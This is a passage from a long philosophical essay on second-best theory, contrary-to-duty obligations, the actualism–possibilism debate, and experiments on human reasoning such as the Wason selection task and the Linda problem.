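Lancaster's example had three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody could change, and a monopoly that the government regulated. He showed that the regulated price should generally be above marginal cost. To see why, suppose a railway charges £6 for a trip that costs £2 to provide, and the government cannot change that fare. It can set the fare for a bus on the same route, where a trip also costs £2 to provide. In a perfect economy the bus fare would be £2.

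Now suppose the government raises the bus fare slightly from some level *f*. Of every two passengers who give up the bus, one takes the train and the other stays at home. The one who stays at home valued the ride at about *f*, and it cost £2 to provide, so the loss is *f* − 2. The one who switches was nearly indifferent between bus and train, so the train must be worth about 6 − *f* more to him than the bus, and it costs no more to provide. Raising the fare does good as long as 6 − *f* is greater than *f* − 2, so the best fare is £4, and at £2 too many people take the bus.

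This happens because each fare affects the other service's passengers. A bus in another city, whose passengers never use that railway, should still charge £2. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from economic policy to the choice of abstract normative principles, but it also argues that the theorem's implications in any field are more specific than people usually think. The theorem shows that coming closer to an ideal doesn't always make things better, but not that it usually makes them worse. For example, a cook without chocolate should still wash her hands, because the missing ingredient doesn't change the reason for washing them.

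The theorem does not remove the ideal entirely either, because the same measure, the value of the trips minus their cost, ranks both the perfect economy and the second-best one. The only difference is that the fixed circumstances now include the railway's fare, just as the advice model treats the squash player's temper as fixed. Philosophers later asked a similar question about whether bringing credences closer to coherence always improves them.

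Finding the second best takes a lot of knowledge. *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967) objected that economists had mostly assumed a policy-maker who knows everything, so the calculations still relied on an ideal agent. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* considers the theory suitable for blackboard demonstrations but useless for real public issues. That seems too harsh. A government would need to know how many passengers would switch to find the exact fare of £4, but if it knows only that some would, it can still tell that the fare should be a little above £2.

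### Chisholm's four sentences

Logicians had a related problem in working out what people should do after they break a rule. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when somebody has failed in another duty. *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says we need them because most people neglect their duties from time to time and should then make the best of a bad situation. Chisholm's example has four sentences.

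1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

This is an ordinary story. The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others.

Standard deontic logic, the simplest formal logic of obligation, cannot represent the story. It counts something as obligatory when it is true in every ideal alternative, a possible situation in which all obligations are met. Sentence 1 means that Jones goes in all of these situations, and sentence 2 means that he tells his neighbours in all of those in which he goes, so he ought to tell them. But sentences 3 and 4 together imply that he ought not to. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) points out that if a thing and its opposite were both obligatory, both would be true in every ideal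 alternative, so there could be no ideal alternatives. Standard deontic logic assumes that there is at least one.

One might try to avoid the problem by rewriting a sentence. In sentence 2 the "ought" covers the whole conditional, while in sentence 3 it covers only the second half. Let *g* mean that Jones goes, *t* that he tells them, and O that something ought to be so. Each of the two sentences can be written either way, so there are four combinations.

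| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(if *g*, then *t*) | If not *g*, then O(not *t*) | The four sentences are inconsistent |
| O(if *g*, then *t*) | O(if not *g*, then not *t*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| If *g*, then O(*t*) | If not *g*, then O(not *t*) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| If *g*, then O(*t*) | O(if not *g*, then not *t*) | Both of these follow |

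The unwanted consequences come from the logic's weak "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. In the second row, Jones goes in every ideal alternative, so every conditional beginning "if he does not go" is true in all of them. The same reasoning would prove that it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he burns his neighbours' house down.

The problem arises because Jones does not stay at home in any ideal alternative, so these alternatives cannot show what he should do if he does. The example model had much the same problem, because a calm squash player has no reason to cool off.

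### Conditional "ought"

In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed a conditional "ought" that makes the condition part of the obligation. On his account, "given A, it ought to be that B" is true when B holds in all the best possibilities where A holds. David Lewis developed a similar account in the 1970s that does not assume there is always a best possibility. Lewis's account requires, roughly, that some possibility with both A and B be better than every possibility with A but not B.

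Suppose that going and telling the neighbours is worth 10, going without telling them 7, staying at home without telling them 4, and telling them he is coming but staying at home 0. The first option is best, so Jones ought to go. Given that he goes, he ought to tell them, since 10 is more than 7. Given that he stays at home, he ought not to tell them, since 4 is more than 0. All four of Chisholm's sentences can now be true together.

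They are also independent. If the neighbours liked a kind message even from someone who never turned up, the last value might rise from 0 to 5. Sentence 3 would then be false, and the others would be unaffected.

Once Jones has stayed at home, it seems natural to drop the condition and say that he ought not to tell them. It seems equally natural to infer from sentences 1 and 2 that he ought to tell them, but accepting both inferences brings back the contradiction. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, note that logicians have proposed two quite different kinds of conditional "ought", each of which captures only part of how the word works. Of these two inferences, Hansson's kind allows only the one that Jones ought to tell them. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) keeps the ordinary "ought" but replaces the weak "if" with a stronger conditional of Lewis's, about what would be true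 if its first half were. This allows only the inference that he ought not to tell them.

Thomason and a colleague argue that nobody has found a definitive solution because the paradox is several problems. One, they say, is that even an unconditional "ought" depends on context. Kratzer's account of fixed circumstances supports this. Early in the day, a neighbour can truly say that Jones ought to tell the neighbours he is coming. After he has missed the last bus, a friend can truly say that he ought not to tell them that, because the friend, unlike the neighbour, holds his absence fixed.

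### The gentle murderer

James Forrester made the paradox sharper in 1984. Suppose a man ought not to murder his rival, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. If he then murders him, it seems to follow that he ought to murder him gently. Murdering someone gently entails murdering him, and under standard deontic logic any act entailed by an obligatory act is also obligatory, so the man ought to murder his rival.

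Conditional "ought" blocks this conclusion. Among the possibilities in which the man commits the murder, the best are those in which he murders gently. He murders in all of them, so "given that he murders, he ought to murder" counts as true, but it is as trivial as telling Marta that she ought to say "£94" once every fact about her evening is fixed. It does not imply that he ought to murder when the murder is not part of the condition.

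Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested in 1985 that the "ought" covers only the manner of the act, so that the murder a murderer commits ought to be gentle. Other philosophers reject the rule about entailment. All these replies preserve the sensible claim that a murderer should at least be gentle. A clinic that gives clean needles to people who inject drugs relies on a claim of the same form.

### Professor Procrastinate

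A murderer cannot defend himself by saying that he was going to do it anyway, because he could have refrained. Philosophers disagree about whether a prediction of what an agent will do should affect what the agent ought to do. The dispute usually starts from an example in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). In the example, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a new book. He can write the review, but if he accepts the invitation he will keep putting it off. If he declines, someone less expert will write it.

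| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 6 |
| Accepts and does not write it | 0 |

Actualists hold that he should do whatever would turn out best, given how he would actually behave afterwards. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 6, so he should decline. Possibilists hold that he should do whatever is part of the best course of action open to him over his whole life. That course is worth 10 and begins with accepting, so he should accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces actualism to 1976, when Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) and Jordan Howard Sobel developed it independently. It also emphasises that the two sides can agree about everything the professor can and would do while disagreeing about which of the things he can do count as relevant options.

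The example assumes there is a definite fact about what the professor would do if he accepted. *Probabilism* (2023) objects that this assumption conflicts with the idea that a free agent's future is open. One could use chances instead. If he would write the review with probability *q*, accepting is worth 10*q* on average, which is more than 6 only when *q* is above 0.6.

### Objections to actualism

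The usual complaint about actualism is that it excuses people because of their own vices. A reliable colleague with the same expertise should accept the invitation and write the review, while Procrastinate gets out of the work because he is lazy. An actualist can reply that Procrastinate may still deserve blame for his laziness, and that telling him to decline isn't praising him.

That reply is less convincing in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A murderer can easily kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he should kill someone today. It is hard to accept that he should commit one murder to avoid ten others that he could simply decide not to commit.

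Jackson and Pargetter weaken this objection by adding a second "ought". The professor ought to decline, but he also ought to accept and write. The first "ought" concerns how to reply to the invitation, and the second concerns the whole course of action. He cannot do both, yet Jackson and Pargetter insist that an ethical theory must leave people able to meet all their obligations. They answer, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that he can still avoid doing anything wrong. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that would be false, and he would never have had an obligation to decline.

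This is ingenious, but it commits Jackson and Pargetter to saying that he ought to accept and write while denying that he ought to accept. Their view also depends heavily on how one divides up the options. Imagine a woman who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in descending order of value, and who would kill someone if she did not gamble. If the only question is whether to gamble, their view implies that she should, even though she could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can add that she should go to work when all three options are listed, but she then has two answers and still needs to know which one to act on.

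### Objections to possibilism

Possibilism can require an act that foreseeably leads to disaster. Suppose that a missing review would ruin the book's author, so that accepting and not writing is worth −1,000 instead of 0. Possibilism still implies that the reviewer should accept, because the best course of action begins with accepting. This holds however low the value in the last row of the table is.

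Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations, as in discussions of Chisholm's paradox. The professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write. Given that he will not write, he has a conditional obligation to decline. This gives the possibilist a sensible account of the disaster, but the professor still has to answer the invitation, and he needs to know whether he may take his own laziness as given.

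A friend who knew the professor well would advise him to decline. Fred Feldman accepted that this would be the right advice, but denied that it would be true. He compared the case to that of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child's turning right, one should say "turn left". The comparison shows that good advice can be false, but the advice to the child works because he disobeys it, whereas the professor gets the better result by doing what his friend recommends.

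In 2009 Christopher Woodard raised a similar problem about prudence. A woman who is afraid of flying would benefit from a trip, but if she bought a ticket, she would not board the plane. Possibilism seems to imply that she should buy it and waste her money. Zimmerman answers that both prudence and morality depend on what the agent can control, and she can board the plane. That is consistent, but it still commits possibilism to saying that she should buy the ticket, which few people would accept.

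Possibilism can also be too lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson imagined an apathetic man, Andy, who can play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight and give tomorrow. The two plans are equally good, but he will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits the video games because they belong to one of the best plans, even though he will keep his money if he plays them. Actualism requires him to read Singer.

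### What the agent can now ensure

Goldman revised her actualism in 1978 because of a case in which the agent's choices are simultaneous. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow lorry. It would be best to stay in lane without accelerating (say 10), next best to change lanes and accelerate (6), and worse to change lanes without accelerating (3). Accelerating while staying in lane would be worst, because she would hit the lorry (0). In fact she is going to change lanes without accelerating. If we hold the change of lane fixed, she should accelerate, since 6 is more than 3. If we hold her speed fixed, she should stay in lane, since 10 is more than 3. But if she followed both recommendations, she would accelerate while staying in lane and hit the lorry.

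The mistake is to treat as fixed something that she is still deciding. Douglas Portmore builds on this point in securitism, a view he developed in a 2011 book. On this view, an agent should do what belongs to the best course of action that she can now secure, roughly by forming an intention that would carry it through. Her future failings count as fixed only if no present intention would prevent them. Portmore also requires the attitudes involved to be reasonable. If a man could ensure that he eats a healthy dinner only by convincing himself, absurdly, that his life depended on it, he has no obligation to do so.

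Under securitism, whether Procrastinate should accept therefore depends on whether he can ensure today that he will write the review. Suppose he would accept while already planning to shirk, but would write the review if he firmly decided today to do so. Then he can secure the 10 and should accept. If instead any resolution he makes today will have worn off by the deadline, he should decline unless he can commit himself another way. For example, if he could accept and have the editor telephone every morning until the review was done, and this was worth 9 after allowing for the annoyance, he should do that.

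Critics object that this still excuses some vices, because a person bad enough to defeat all his own present resolutions has fewer obligations than a better person. Jacob Ross raised a different problem in 2012. Suppose kidnappers are going to corrupt Sally's character. Whatever she intends now, she will kill at least one person in five years, although she will be able to refrain when the time comes. Securitism implies that she now ought to kill exactly one person in five years, but that when the day comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross proposed that at every time an agent ought to do the best she can at that time, holding fixed only what is not up to her then. On his view, Sally is never obliged to kill anyone. A securitist can answer that Sally now has no more control over her later choices than over a stranger's, and should plan around them as she would around a stranger's. This is a good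 reason to take precautions, such as locking up the knives, but it does not mean that she ought to kill anyone.

### Whether the two sides mean the same thing

Perhaps actualists and possibilists are using "ought" in different senses. Timmerman and Yishai Cohen argued for a hybrid view of this kind in 2016. On their view, the professor's moral obligation is what he ought to do in the possibilist sense, but he also ought, in a practical sense, to do whatever is least wrong given his failings. Michael McKinsey had proposed a series of levels of duty in 1979. If Ben can press no button or one of three, which would kill one, two and three people respectively, his primary duty is to press none. If he will in fact press the third, he also has a secondary duty to press the first and a tertiary duty to press the second.

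In Kratzer's terms, the possibilist leaves the professor's future conduct open and the actualist holds it fixed, which explains why each verdict sounds right in some contexts. A colleague complaining about the missing review will say he ought to have accepted and written it, while the editor wondering whom to invite will hope he declines. This explanation does not entirely settle the dispute, because the professor can give only one reply. Securitism is the most useful of these views when he is deciding, since it distinguishes failings he can remedy by deciding differently from those he can only plan around. The possibilist's standard seems better for judging him afterwards, because he was able to write the review all along.

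A similar disagreement arises over harm. Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, argues that the leading accounts of harm and benefit assume actualism, and that a possibilist account avoids several objections to them. Suppose a vandal slashes one of a driver's tyres and would otherwise have slashed all four. If harm means leaving someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, he has not harmed her, and has even benefited her. But he has harmed her if we compare what he did with what he could have done, which was to leave the car alone.

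The 2007 commenter asked what room there is for "should" once we have assumed that agents are flawed. The description of Procrastinate's case includes his flaw, yet actualists, possibilists and securitists can each say exactly what he should do and what would change their verdict, without needing a perfect reasoner. Even possibilists require only that he accept some work and then do it. But all three assume that he could write the review although he won't, and the commenter denies this in the other argument, from causation.

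## 1971 to 2000: experiments on human reasoning

Everyone who argues about Professor Procrastinate assumes that he has beliefs, desires and intentions. In 1971 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett began to argue that we can describe something in these terms only if we treat it as rational. If he is right, there is a limit to how flawed an agent can be, because a creature that reasoned badly enough would have no beliefs to criticise. Around the same time, psychologists were collecting evidence that ordinary people reason badly on some quite simple tasks.

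### How irrational a believer can be

We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will move sensibly. Dennett calls anything we can predict in this way an intentional system. To work out its beliefs, we ask which ones it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history. On this view, the 2007 commenter could not say what a flawed system believes without relying on "should", because attributing a belief already involves judging what the system should believe.

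Stich (1985) argues in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that if only rational systems have beliefs, as Dennett holds, no experiment could ever show that people infer irrationally. Inferring means forming new beliefs from old ones, so people who reasoned irrationally would not be inferring at all. Dennett's evidence, which he takes from W. V. Quine, is that when someone seems to hold a blatantly contradictory belief, we suspect that we have misunderstood them. Stich thinks this happens because we can credit people with beliefs as long as they are enough like ourselves. We can easily describe someone who gets a logic puzzle wrong because we can imagine doing the same, and we are at a loss only when we cannot imagine making the error.

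Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, reached a view related to Dennett's by thinking about how to interpret a stranger's language. Suppose a traveller guesses that a word means "rain", but her hosts keep saying it on cloudless days as they hang out the washing. She should conclude that she has misunderstood the word, not that they have bizarre beliefs about rain. She cannot learn what they mean unless she assumes that most of their beliefs are true and fit together reasonably well. Stich points out that Davidson's view requires the hosts only to think much as the traveller does, not to be ideally rational.

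Davidson could therefore allow particular pieces of irrationality, as he did in his 1982 paper "Paradoxes of Irrationality". Suppose Dora counts her fear of the drill as a reason for staying at home, decides that saving her tooth matters more, and stays at home anyway. On Davidson's account, her fear is one of the reasons she weighs, but it also causes her to ignore the principle that she should do what she judges best overall, without being a reason to ignore it. He compares this to one person influencing another. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish to draw you in causes your desire to enter, but it isn't your reason for entering. Davidson concluded that one mind can contain partly separate parts that affect each other in this way.

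Dora's lapse is the kind of failure that Korsgaard thought Hume's followers could not describe. We can understand it because the rest of her thinking about teeth, drills and dentists is in order. But Davidson doesn't say how much of her thinking can go wrong before we stop understanding her, and we probably cannot settle that in advance by interpreting her.

### Four cards

The English psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. In a version that Stich describes, participants saw four cards, each with its left or right half masked. They had to name the cards they needed to unmask to decide whether every card with a circle on its left half also had one on its right half.

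| Card | What participants could see | Could the hidden half make the rule false? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A circle on the left | Yes, if there is no circle on the right |
| B | No circle on the left | No |
| C | A circle on the right | No |
| D | No circle on the right | Yes, if there is a circle on the left |

Five of 128 university students gave the correct answer, A and D. The most common wrong answers were A and C, and A alone. Some of those who had chosen only A then took the masks off A and D and found a circle under each. Many of them agreed that D made the rule false, but still insisted that they had needed to see only A. These students defended their answers, so it would be strange to deny that they had beliefs about the cards.

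People do much better with some other material. In one experiment, participants looked at envelopes and tested the rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it". Of the 24 participants, 22 correctly chose to turn over the sealed envelope and the one with a cheaper stamp. In 1982, however, Richard Griggs and James Cox found that students in Florida, who had never lived under a postal rule like this, did no better with the envelopes than with abstract symbols. But 29 of 40 succeeded when they imagined being a police officer checking that beer drinkers were old enough to drink. Realistic detail is evidently not enough. People seem to do better when they know the rule and are looking for someone who has broken it.

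Perhaps the students with the circles were following a different norm. *Bridging the Gap Between the Normative and the Descriptive* (Tomat, 2024) uses the selection task to illustrate what some psychologists call the problem of arbitration, which is how to decide which system of norms applies. Oaksford and Chater suggest that participants choose the cards from which they expect to learn most. A doctor who suspects that a rare berry causes a rash would do well to question people who have eaten the berry and people who have the rash, which corresponds to choosing A and C. Questioning everybody in the country without a rash would take years and reveal very little. This is a sensible way to test a rule about a large population, but it is less convincing as a defence of the 128 students, because the experimenters had asked them about four cards.

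### Linda

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a problem that needs even less working out. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second.

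People who think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone whose credence that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05 can give at most 0.05 to her being a bank teller and a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and she resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

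Critics replied that participants might be answering a different question, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist because it appeared next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Tversky and Kahneman had tested this by changing the shorter description to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share making the mistake fell from 85 to 57 per cent, so the critics' reading explains some of the answers but not most.

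Asking about numbers reduces the mistake more. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked people to imagine 100 women who fitted Linda's description and to say how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. About two in ten made the mistake, compared with about nine in ten of those given the usual wording. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer took such results to show that people reason well about frequencies. He also argued that on some accounts of probability, a single event, such as Linda having a certain job, has no probability, so the laws of probability do not apply to it. In 2001 Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about the matter, published experiments they had designed together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter. They still found the mistake in some versions that used numbers, so the wording does not account for the whole effect.

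### Cohen's argument

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (2012) argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, that no experiment of this kind could reveal a fault in people's basic ability to reason. His argument, as Stich presents it, starts from the claim that our only evidence about which ways of reasoning are right is people's intuitions, their immediate and untaught judgements that a conclusion follows. On this view, a theory of how people ought to reason is the simplest set of principles that fits most of these judgements, and a few exceptions do not refute it, just as a few odd readings do not refute a law about gases.

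A psychologist who wants to describe people's reasoning competence, the ability behind their judgements, will start from the same intuitions and look for the simplest principles that fit most of them, so she will arrive at the same theory. People's competence therefore always matches the norms. Their mistakes are errors of performance that come from tiredness, distraction or a poor memory. Similarly, a speaker who loses track of a long sentence and ends it ungrammatically still knows the grammar of her language.

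If the argument worked, the standard for flawed people would be their own ability with the slips removed, and it would not depend on an ideal reasoner.

The comparison with grammar raises another objection. French and English speakers have different linguistic competences, and nobody asks which is correct. Stich sees no reason to assume that everyone reasons with the same competence, and he thinks the experiments make large differences very likely. Cohen's method would then produce several sets of norms. If each person's competence were right for her, a stupid inference would be acceptable as long as it came from a sufficiently stupid competence. Treating the majority's competence as right is also a problem, because most people may share a bad habit. In a later paper, *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich argued that his most serious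 objection counts against a whole tradition in the theory of knowledge.

The results of the selection task are a problem for Cohen even if everyone's competence is the same. The students tended to make the same two mistakes, and many kept defending them. If they had merely been distracted, we would expect them to make varied mistakes and recognise them when someone pointed them out.

### Fallacies that survive reflection

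Stich and Nisbett's *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) had already attacked an earlier account of the same kind, by Nelson Goodman. Goodman held that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other. We give up a rule if it leads to inferences we cannot accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Philosophers call agreement between the two reflective equilibrium.

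Bad rules can pass this test. A roulette player who has lost all evening on 17 may believe that 17 is now more likely because it is overdue. This is the gambler's fallacy, since a fair wheel is no more likely to stop at 17 after a long run without it. Many players bet this way, and Stich and Nisbett see no reason to think they would reject the rule if asked. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed it in his 1874 logic textbook, where he wrote that a face of a die becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. His rule and his judgements agreed, so on Goodman's account he was justified.

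Another of their examples concerns a medical treatment.

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

In each row, 87.5 per cent of the patients recovered, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Yet many people who see figures like these conclude that it does, because there were 581 cures or because most treated patients recovered. Their inferences fit the rule "if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely", which they are prepared to endorse.

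Goodman's defenders can say that people would give up such rules if they reflected longer. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often happens. When they asked believers in the gambler's fallacy how earlier throws of a die could affect later ones, many became receptive to the correct rule. But they also tried the reverse with a few people who had rejected the fallacy, arguing that a fair coin must produce extra tails after a long run of heads, or the totals could never even out. These people began to waver, and the researchers stopped for moral reasons before converting anyone. The argument is wrong because the proportion of heads can approach half without any extra tails. After ten heads in a row, another 1,000 tosses will on average add 500 of each, bringing the proportion of heads down to about 50.5 per cent.

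Stich and Nisbett say that some of this evidence is anecdotal. Coppée's textbook alone is enough to show that a rule can be in reflective equilibrium for somebody and still be wrong, but the evidence does not show how common such cases are.

Stich and Nisbett first proposed that a rule is justified when it fits the considered practice of experts. They then noticed that this would make it contradictory to say that the experts are wrong, when saying so is at worst foolish. They therefore amended the proposal so that calling a rule justified means that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. This lets someone reject expert opinion without contradiction, but it has a serious drawback. Two people who disagree about whom to trust may have no rational way to settle the matter, and Stich and Nisbett compare such disputes to political ones.

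Edward Stein reviewed the debate in *Without Good Reason* (1996). He distinguished a narrow reflective equilibrium, which considers only judgements and rules about reasoning, from a wide one, which also considers scientific and philosophical theories. Cohen needs the narrow kind, because a psychologist describing the roulette player's competence should not include a theory of probability that the player has never heard of. But the wide kind is a better guide to how the player ought to reason, because it can include that theory. The norms and the description of competence therefore draw on different evidence and need not agree. Stein concluded that philosophical arguments alone could not establish that people are rational. This seems right, but Cohen still has a good point about method, that nobody can work out any norms without relying on some intuitions.

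### The defence from limits

Another defence of the participants is that they broke the rules, but the rules didn't apply to them. It relies on the principle that "ought implies can". If the human brain cannot do what logic or probability theory requires, people aren't irrational for failing to do it. Cherniak's calculation about truth tables shows that this argument is sound for some demands, such as the demand that people check all of their beliefs together for consistency.

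The defence fits these experiments much less well. The selection task involves only four cards and the Linda problem only two descriptions, and some ordinary students solved each of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "limitation". "Young children cannot run a mile in under four minutes" states an inability, while "young children are not excellent runners" rates how well they run. The defence needs a statement of the first kind about reasoning, such as a measured limit on memory. A low rate of correct answers supports only the second kind, since people may do badly at something they could learn in ten minutes.

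Even when the defence succeeds, it is only an excuse. If the students could not have seen that card D mattered, they were not to blame for leaving it out, but they still gave the wrong answer.

One can also read the argument from limits as a claim about what works. A mind with little time and memory may reach its goals better by using a quick rule that sometimes breaks the laws of logic than by trying and failing to follow those laws. This reading is more promising because it gives a reason to use the quick rule. But the limits then only partly explain why breaking a norm can help, and a mind without them might sometimes have the same reason to break it. The argument also no longer guarantees that people reason well. Researchers have to find out whether the rules people actually use serve them well.

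### Rules and environments

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a rule ecologically rational to the extent that it suits the environment in which someone uses it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a rule is good without specifying the environment.

One of their examples is the recognition heuristic. A person using it to judge which of two cities is larger, who has heard of only one, chooses that one. Suppose a quiz draws pairs at random from 100 cities, and a contestant has heard of 50. She will recognise one city in about half of the pairs, both in about a quarter, and neither in the rest. If she is right 80 per cent of the time when she recognises only one, 60 per cent when she recognises both, and 50 per cent when she recognises neither and guesses, she will get about 68 per cent of the answers right. A contestant who has heard of all 100 cities can never use the heuristic.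 If he is also right 60 per cent of the time when he recognises both cities, he will score 60 per cent.

Now suppose the cities are famous for their football teams or their murders, so the one she has heard of is the larger only half the time. Her score falls to 52 per cent, even though she and her rule are unchanged, and she would do better if she knew all of the cities.

The standard here is the number of right answers, which researchers can count without imagining an ideal reasoner. Ramsey similarly judged a habit by how often it leads to truth, and both approaches face the difficulty of deciding how wide a range of cases to count. The rule works well on some lists of cities and badly on others, and a person may not know which kind she has.

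Dennett hoped that natural selection would fit a creature's rules to its surroundings. Animals with mostly true beliefs should do better than their rivals, so evolution should favour rules that lead to truth. Stich replies with experiments on rats. A rat that eats food with an unusual flavour and falls ill up to twelve hours later will avoid that flavour from then on, even when radiation caused the illness. In the wild, most of a rat's illnesses may have nothing to do with unusual food. If so, the rule is usually wrong, but evolution could still favour it, because missing a meal does the rat little harm and eating poison may kill it.

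Stich also describes a toad that learns from one attempt not to eat a noxious kind of millipede, but will swallow small metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Its feeding rule generally works on what toads usually meet, but works poorly on pellets. People often have to reason about things their ancestors never met, such as the safety of a nuclear reactor, so a long history of success is not much of a guarantee that their ways of reasoning will work.

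### What the better reasoners do

By the 1990s there were four ways to explain a wrong answer without calling the person irrational: they might have had a momentary lapse, lacked the mental capacity, followed a better norm than the experimenter's, or understood the question differently. Kahneman compared these to a defence lawyer's excuses, one of which is bound to work. In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed testing these explanations by looking at which people gave which answer, whereas earlier debates had concentrated on the most common answer to each problem.

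If mistakes are momentary lapses, people who err on one task should be no more likely than others to err on another. Stanovich and West gave students several tasks, including the selection task, statistics problems, and valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. They found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 among scores on these and some other tasks, so Cohen's slips of performance cannot be the whole explanation.

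They then compared the answers with scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test that they used to measure mental capacity. In a group of about 180 students, the correlations ranged from 0.35 for statistical reasoning to 0.47 for judging the arguments. In a group of about 530, the correlation with a combined score for seven tasks was 0.55. Capacity evidently matters, but for each problem, some students with below-average SAT scores found the solution, so a lack of capacity did not make the problems impossible for most of the students.

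Their test of the norms themselves came from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Tversky, who suggested that people who understand a sound principle better should be more willing to accept it. If so, the most able students' answers are evidence about which answer is right. Some critics of the experiments had already argued this way. The psychologist N. E. Wetherick wrote in 1971 that he would take the selection task seriously if the people who got it "right" turned out to be more intelligent or have better degrees. In the results below, the people who got it "right" did have higher test scores.

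| Rule in the selection task | Students who solved it | Mean SAT score of those who solved it | Mean SAT score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule describing tickets, with destinations on one side | 17 of 214 | 1,270 | 1,187 |
| Beer drinkers must be over 21 | 143 of 215 | 1,206 | 1,170 |
| A manager must approve sales of over $30 | 127 of 214 | 1,198 | 1,189 |

The gap is largest for the descriptive rule, the one whose interpretation psychologists dispute. The Linda problem gave a similar result. Of 150 students, 121 committed the conjunction fallacy, and their mean score was 82 points below that of the 29 who avoided it. If the fallacy came from a clever reading of what the experimenter meant, one would expect the more able students to commit it more often. Stanovich and West inferred that the experimenters' norms were the right ones for these problems.

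They explained the more common answers by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. One is quick and automatic, and interprets a problem using what a person knows about the world and about what speakers usually mean. The other is slow and effortful, and can apply a rule regardless of the subject matter. They suggested that the quick kind evolved because it helped people pass on their genes, which is not always what a person wants. Someone who uses contraception, for example, puts her own goals ahead of passing on her genes. So even if the usual answer to the Linda problem comes from a well-adapted habit, the habit may not serve the person who has it.

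Later work gives reasons for caution. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks. Even at 0.35, differences in intelligence account for only about an eighth of the variation in the answers. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne et al. (2021) ask whether the two are distinct at all, since tests of rationality mostly consist of new problems, and intelligence tests in large part measure the ability to solve new problems. If they are not distinct, the correlations are weaker evidence about norms. The SAT also rewards students who take a question exactly as the examiner intended, and such students might agree with Tversky and Kahneman about the Linda problem whether or not the two were right.

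### Whether flawed reasoners can supply the norm

Stanovich and West's method seems to give the wrong answer in one case from their own results. Suppose one person in 1,000 has AIDS, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of people without it. Students estimated how likely a randomly chosen person who tests positive is to have AIDS. Those who answered above 90 per cent were more able, on average, than those who answered below 10 per cent. When the researchers explained the standard solution, students did not shift strongly towards it.

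Stanovich and West thought this might mean psychologists had been applying the wrong norm. That is a reasonable suspicion for some similar problems, because it can be unclear whether a general statistic is relevant to the individual. It is hard to believe here, because the question says the person is chosen at random. Of every 1,000 people, one has AIDS and tests positive, and about 50 others test positive without having it. So the chance that someone who tests positive has AIDS is about one in 51, or 2 per cent, even if the ablest students disagree.

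That answer comes from counting people, not from the practice of experts or gamblers, and finding it takes no superhuman powers. The same is true of the Linda problem, since a room can't contain more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Flawed people do the counting, and if none of them had ever found it convincing, nobody would know the norm, which supports Cohen's point about method. But that point concerns how people discover a norm, and Coppée's readers could have discovered that he was wrong by rolling a die.

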